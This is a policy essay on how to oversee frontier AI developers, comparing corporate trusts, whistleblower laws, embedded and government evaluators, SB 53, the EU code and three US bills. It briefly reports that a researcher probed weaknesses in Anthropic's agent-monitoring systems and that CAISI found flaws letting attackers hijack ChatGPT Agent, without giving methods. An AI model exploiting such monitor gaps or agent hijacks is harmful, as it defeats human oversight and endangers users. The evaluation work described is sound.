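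The committee therefore has real power and fairly good access, but it is less independent. The foundation and the company had nearly the same board members when the change took effect, and the conditions required only two foundation directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year. The committee also depends on company staff for most of its information. The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, so a long delay that halved the company's value would cost the foundation about $65 billion that it could have given away. Even a committee member who owns no shares could find that loss hard to ignore.

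Formal power may also fail when a board uses it. OpenAI's earlier board dismissed Altman in 2023 but could not make the decision last. The new conditions are stronger in one respect, because two state officials outside the company can enforce them.

Anthropic relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it set up in 2023. The trustees elect some of the company's directors, with the number rising over time to a majority. They own no shares and choose their own successors, which gives them more freedom from the developer's money than OpenAI's foundation has. However, Anthropic picked the first trustees, and the trust's power is indirect, since trustees choose directors but don't decide on launches. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a failsafe for an untested design, which is reasonable, but it leaves final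 control of the trust with people who profit from the company.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed giving a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate seats on AI companies' boards (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). The other directors could outvote these outsiders, but the outsiders would at least see the board papers. Executives would also have to certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that the company was safe and complied with the rules. This should deter executives from hiding dangers they know about, but the director who sincerely reads 2% as 0.8% would still sign.

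### Protection for people who speak up

Staff can give outsiders facts that the company would rather keep private. Official secrecy silenced Joseph Rotblat when he left Los Alamos, but contracts have more often kept AI staff from speaking out. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and that he had not known about this but should have. OpenAI then released former staff from the promise.

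California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers from retaliating against employees who manage serious risks and report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or a superior. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to Tam's *United States*, Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal reporting and whistleblowers.

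These protections help most when someone inside the company already sees the danger. They do little about self-deception shared by a whole team, and an employee who sees the danger may know only part of the work. California's rule also focuses on staff whose job is to manage risk, but an engineer elsewhere in the company might be the one to notice that a test was quietly dropped.

### Evaluators inside the building

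METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI agents for dangerous abilities, says that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though they give it free use of their models. It still isn't fully independent, because it relies on developers for that access. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, says that METR and similar groups "survive on whatever access they can negotiate". A developer can give a considerate evaluator early access to its next model and deny it to a troublesome one.

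Evaluators with closer access have found problems. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its researchers had spent three weeks trying to get past the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. He found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that on 30 November Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement.

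An evaluator who worked inside the company, with access to its systems, could see the tests it ran and dropped, the failures it explained away, and the arguments in its internal messages. An outsider needs these facts to tell a fair estimate from a wishful one. But after a year there, the evaluator could start to think like a colleague. American bank regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks, and they rotate the lead examiner every few years to limit this kind of capture, in which overseers come to serve the industry they oversee. AI evaluators could rotate too, but there are so few of them that each move would lose scarce knowledge.

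*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares several proposals for turning evaluation into a profession like accounting. One is a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency, but doesn't require access to the developer's code, development process or staff. Another, by Miles Brundage and co-authors, defines four levels of assurance. From the second level up, auditors spend months inside a company, study how it manages risk and interview its employees.

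Bodkin and colleagues would add an oral examination. They fear that people are approving work they don't understand, since AI already writes at least three-quarters of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An auditor would pick a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and ask those responsible to explain it without help from AI. They would need to understand its design and what the code does thoroughly, but nobody would expect them to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does. If they failed, that work and any release that depended on it would stop until they had fixed the problem. A team that failed repeatedly could lose permission to release anything.

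The scheme would give auditors a limited power to stop work, which most audit proposals lack. It would detect ignorance better than absorption in the work or misjudgement. Feynman would have passed easily at Los Alamos because he understood the physics. The self-deceiving director would also pass, because she knows her test results thoroughly, even though she weighs them wrongly. Nobody has yet tried the scheme at a leading developer.

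Evaluators have ambitions too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that gives great weight to preventing catastrophes. An evaluator who has spent years warning about AI would gain standing by finding a dangerous model. A sensible way to check for this bias is to see whether the evaluator ever reports that a model is unlikely to be dangerous. METR concluded in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through the dangers it had examined, which an organisation that only wanted to raise alarms would not have done.

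The Trump administration has encouraged outside audits without requiring them. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a one-page White House accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary and the president called "self-policing". According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of that month and to "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by 31 January. The companies also set January dates for their control standards, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

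Under the published terms, each company hires its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. The accord may still be useful, because an auditor has to see something before signing a report, and a company that hired no auditor would have to explain why. But the auditors will have only the access their clients allow, and they will have no power to stop a launch themselves.

### Government testers

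Government evaluators don't depend on developers for business. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which both began in 2023 under other names, test leading models, mostly by agreement with the companies.

Governments have shown more expertise in testing AI than critics often suggest, even though they can't match pay packages of $100 million. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that acts on a user's behalf. An attacker could combine them with a known weakness and take over the agent about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who bring knowledge but also friendships with people at the companies it tests.

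A deeper version of the objection is that nobody has the expertise yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, including third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks, rely on methods that do not yet exist. This weakens any law that only requires a model to pass a test, but developers lack the methods too. If nobody can measure the danger well, there is less reason to rely on an estimate from someone who badly wants to launch, and an overseer can at least insist that the company write down how little it knows.

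The two institutes' larger weakness is that neither can forbid a release by itself, and a company that dislikes an institute's findings could decline to cooperate next time. Governments also have aims that compete with safety. American officials want to stay ahead of China, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Even testers with no ties to OpenAI may depend for their jobs on a minister or president who wants good news.

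### Laws already on the books

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

California's law improves access to information about companies' tests, because a company that misdescribes them now risks a penalty. But each developer still writes its own safety framework. A company that sets its risk limit too high, or misreads the risk while keeping to a sensible limit, can comply with the law. It can also loosen its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The law requires no outside audit and gives the state no power to stop a launch. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's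 implementation of the law to influence AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators first passed also barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, which was the strongest part of the bill. Illinois goes further on audits and, according to Tam, will require an independent check of compliance every year from 2028.

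The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which experts finished in July 2025, requires more of the companies that sign it. Before one of the most capable models goes on sale in Europe, they must send regulators a report on its risks. They must also bring in independent evaluators unless they can show that the model is similar to one already found safe or that they can't find anyone qualified. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act's underlying duties also apply to companies that don't sign. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and order the company to restrict or withdraw it.

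Europe comes closest to supplying all three. Its main gap is that regulators can order the withdrawal only of models that companies sell there, whereas several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that developers were still testing or using privately. Bodkin and colleagues make the same point about any rule that takes effect at public release. A developer could use a model in California for months to build its successor before the EU could order the model withdrawn.

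California may soon close part of that gap. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin describes recommendations by the outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom. Under them, the state could order a model's shutdown in an emergency, independent evaluators would continuously monitor every major developer, and officials could cap how much computing power companies use to have AI do AI research. None of this is law, but the legislature returns on 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

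### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress have proposed. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The table shows where they differ, as of 6 December 2026.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
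| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators |
| Government evaluators embedded in companies | No | No | Yes |
| Power to block | Emergency orders against dangerous models | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block a release; emergency halts |
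| Status | Introduced in July, since revised; not passed | Announced around the start of December; not passed | Discussion draft of 2 December; not passed |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan covers the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since changed, most clearly on state laws. Under that version, developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed verifier, who could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then provisionally suspend work on the model, including its use inside the company, for 45 days. A formal finding would allow a 90-day suspension. Any renewal would require new findings. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

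The verifiers would have excellent access and considerable power, but it is worrying that developers would "retain" them. If each developer chooses its verifier from a list, verifiers will compete to be chosen. The advocacy group Fathom (2026) argues that competition will improve their methods, and that the government can revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proves inadequate. Revocation would deter careless work if failures came to light quickly. But before 2008, credit-rating agencies competed for business from the banks that paid them, and gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. To monitor this risk, the July bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on how independent the verifiers are. The Gujarat example suggests a more direct remedy, in which the regulator would assign each developer a verifier from the list and pay the verifier from a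 common fund.

A developer's optimism could also influence the verifier's decision under the July bill's standard. The verifier would decide whether precautions were good enough for a model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If an enthusiastic developer persuaded the verifier to triple its estimate of the benefits, the maximum risk allowed would triple too. The verifier would therefore have to examine the claimed benefits as sceptically as the risks.

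The emergency power applies only when a catastrophe is present or impending. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to be able to act earlier by pushing companies to close gaps in their precautions. The MONITOR Act avoids the problem by requiring approval before a launch, so an undecided regulator delays the launch instead of permitting it. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

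As written, the SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Regulators could limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research. Rep. Sara Jacobs said the aim was that "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But apart from the emergency powers, most of the act would not take effect for 18 months.

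All three bills put a lot of trust in the Commerce Department. A Secretary who shared Trump's view of the danger might never use the power to block, and one with a grudge might use it against a company that had annoyed the president. The July version of FRONTIER guards against that misuse fairly well, since the Secretary would have to justify each order at a hearing and a court could review it, but nothing comparable would force a reluctant Secretary to act.

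None of the bills is likely to become law soon. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte, who wrote the first FRONTIER Act with Trahan, had hoped for a House vote in December, but he has not formally joined the revised version. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators to join them.

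### What developers have lobbied for

Developers have fought some of these laws and supported others. OpenAI opposed earlier bills, and its opposition to SB 53 went beyond argument. Platformer reported that a sheriff's deputy served an OpenAI subpoena at the home of a non-profit advocate for the bill, as part of the company's inquiry into whether Musk was directing or influencing such groups. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI now backs the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

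A company's support for regulation doesn't show that it wants to be stopped. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. An Anthropic spokesperson called these "sensible policies" that the company had advocated openly since June.

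In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. He thought it read as if business interests had won out over safety. His criticism about payment is fair, since a flat fee doesn't remove an evaluator's wish to be hired again. His criticism of the damage threshold is less persuasive, because the July version of the FRONTIER Act used almost the same figures. Amodei proposed more on 30 November, including government authority to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor.

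Trump sees a different motive, and asked in September when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. One answer is that they expect it to bankrupt their smaller rivals instead. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology co-wrote a paper warning of regulatory capture and of "regulatory moats", rules that large companies can afford but small rivals can't. The FRONTIER Act's size thresholds reduce this danger by placing the heaviest duties on the richest developers. The industry's concern for small firms is mainly about conflicting state laws, which Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, said fall hardest on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

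Bogen also says that outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools to back them up. This suggests judging a developer's lobbying by whether it supports more than testing, since companies that want to look responsible can easily support that. A developer risks more by supporting evaluators it doesn't choose, or a regulator who can stop a launch before disaster is imminent. Campaigning for those would be much better evidence that it was willing to be overruled about its own machine.

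### When overseers are too cautious

Overseers can also be too cautious. The public notices accidents that a regulator allowed but rarely notices when a medicine arrives a year late, so a regulator who cares about her reputation has a motive to refuse approval.

Suppose half of a developer's proposed launches are harmful, each with a 2% risk and a net loss to the public of 10 units. The other half are good, each with a 0.5% risk and a net gain of 5 units. An eager builder goes ahead with 60% of the harmful launches and 95% of the good ones. A cautious overseer, judging separately from the same evidence, would approve 20% of the harmful launches and 80% of the good ones. If both must agree, 12% of the harmful launches and 76% of the good ones go ahead. For each pair of proposals, one harmful and one good, the public loses 1.25 units on average when the builder decides alone and gains 2.6 when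 both must agree.

The overseer in this example blocks a fifth of the good launches that the builder would have made, and the public is still better off. But if good proposals outnumbered harmful ones by more than about five to one, her caution would do more harm than good. That is a reason to require approval only for the few most capable models. The benefit also disappears if she relies only on the builder's estimates instead of making her own.
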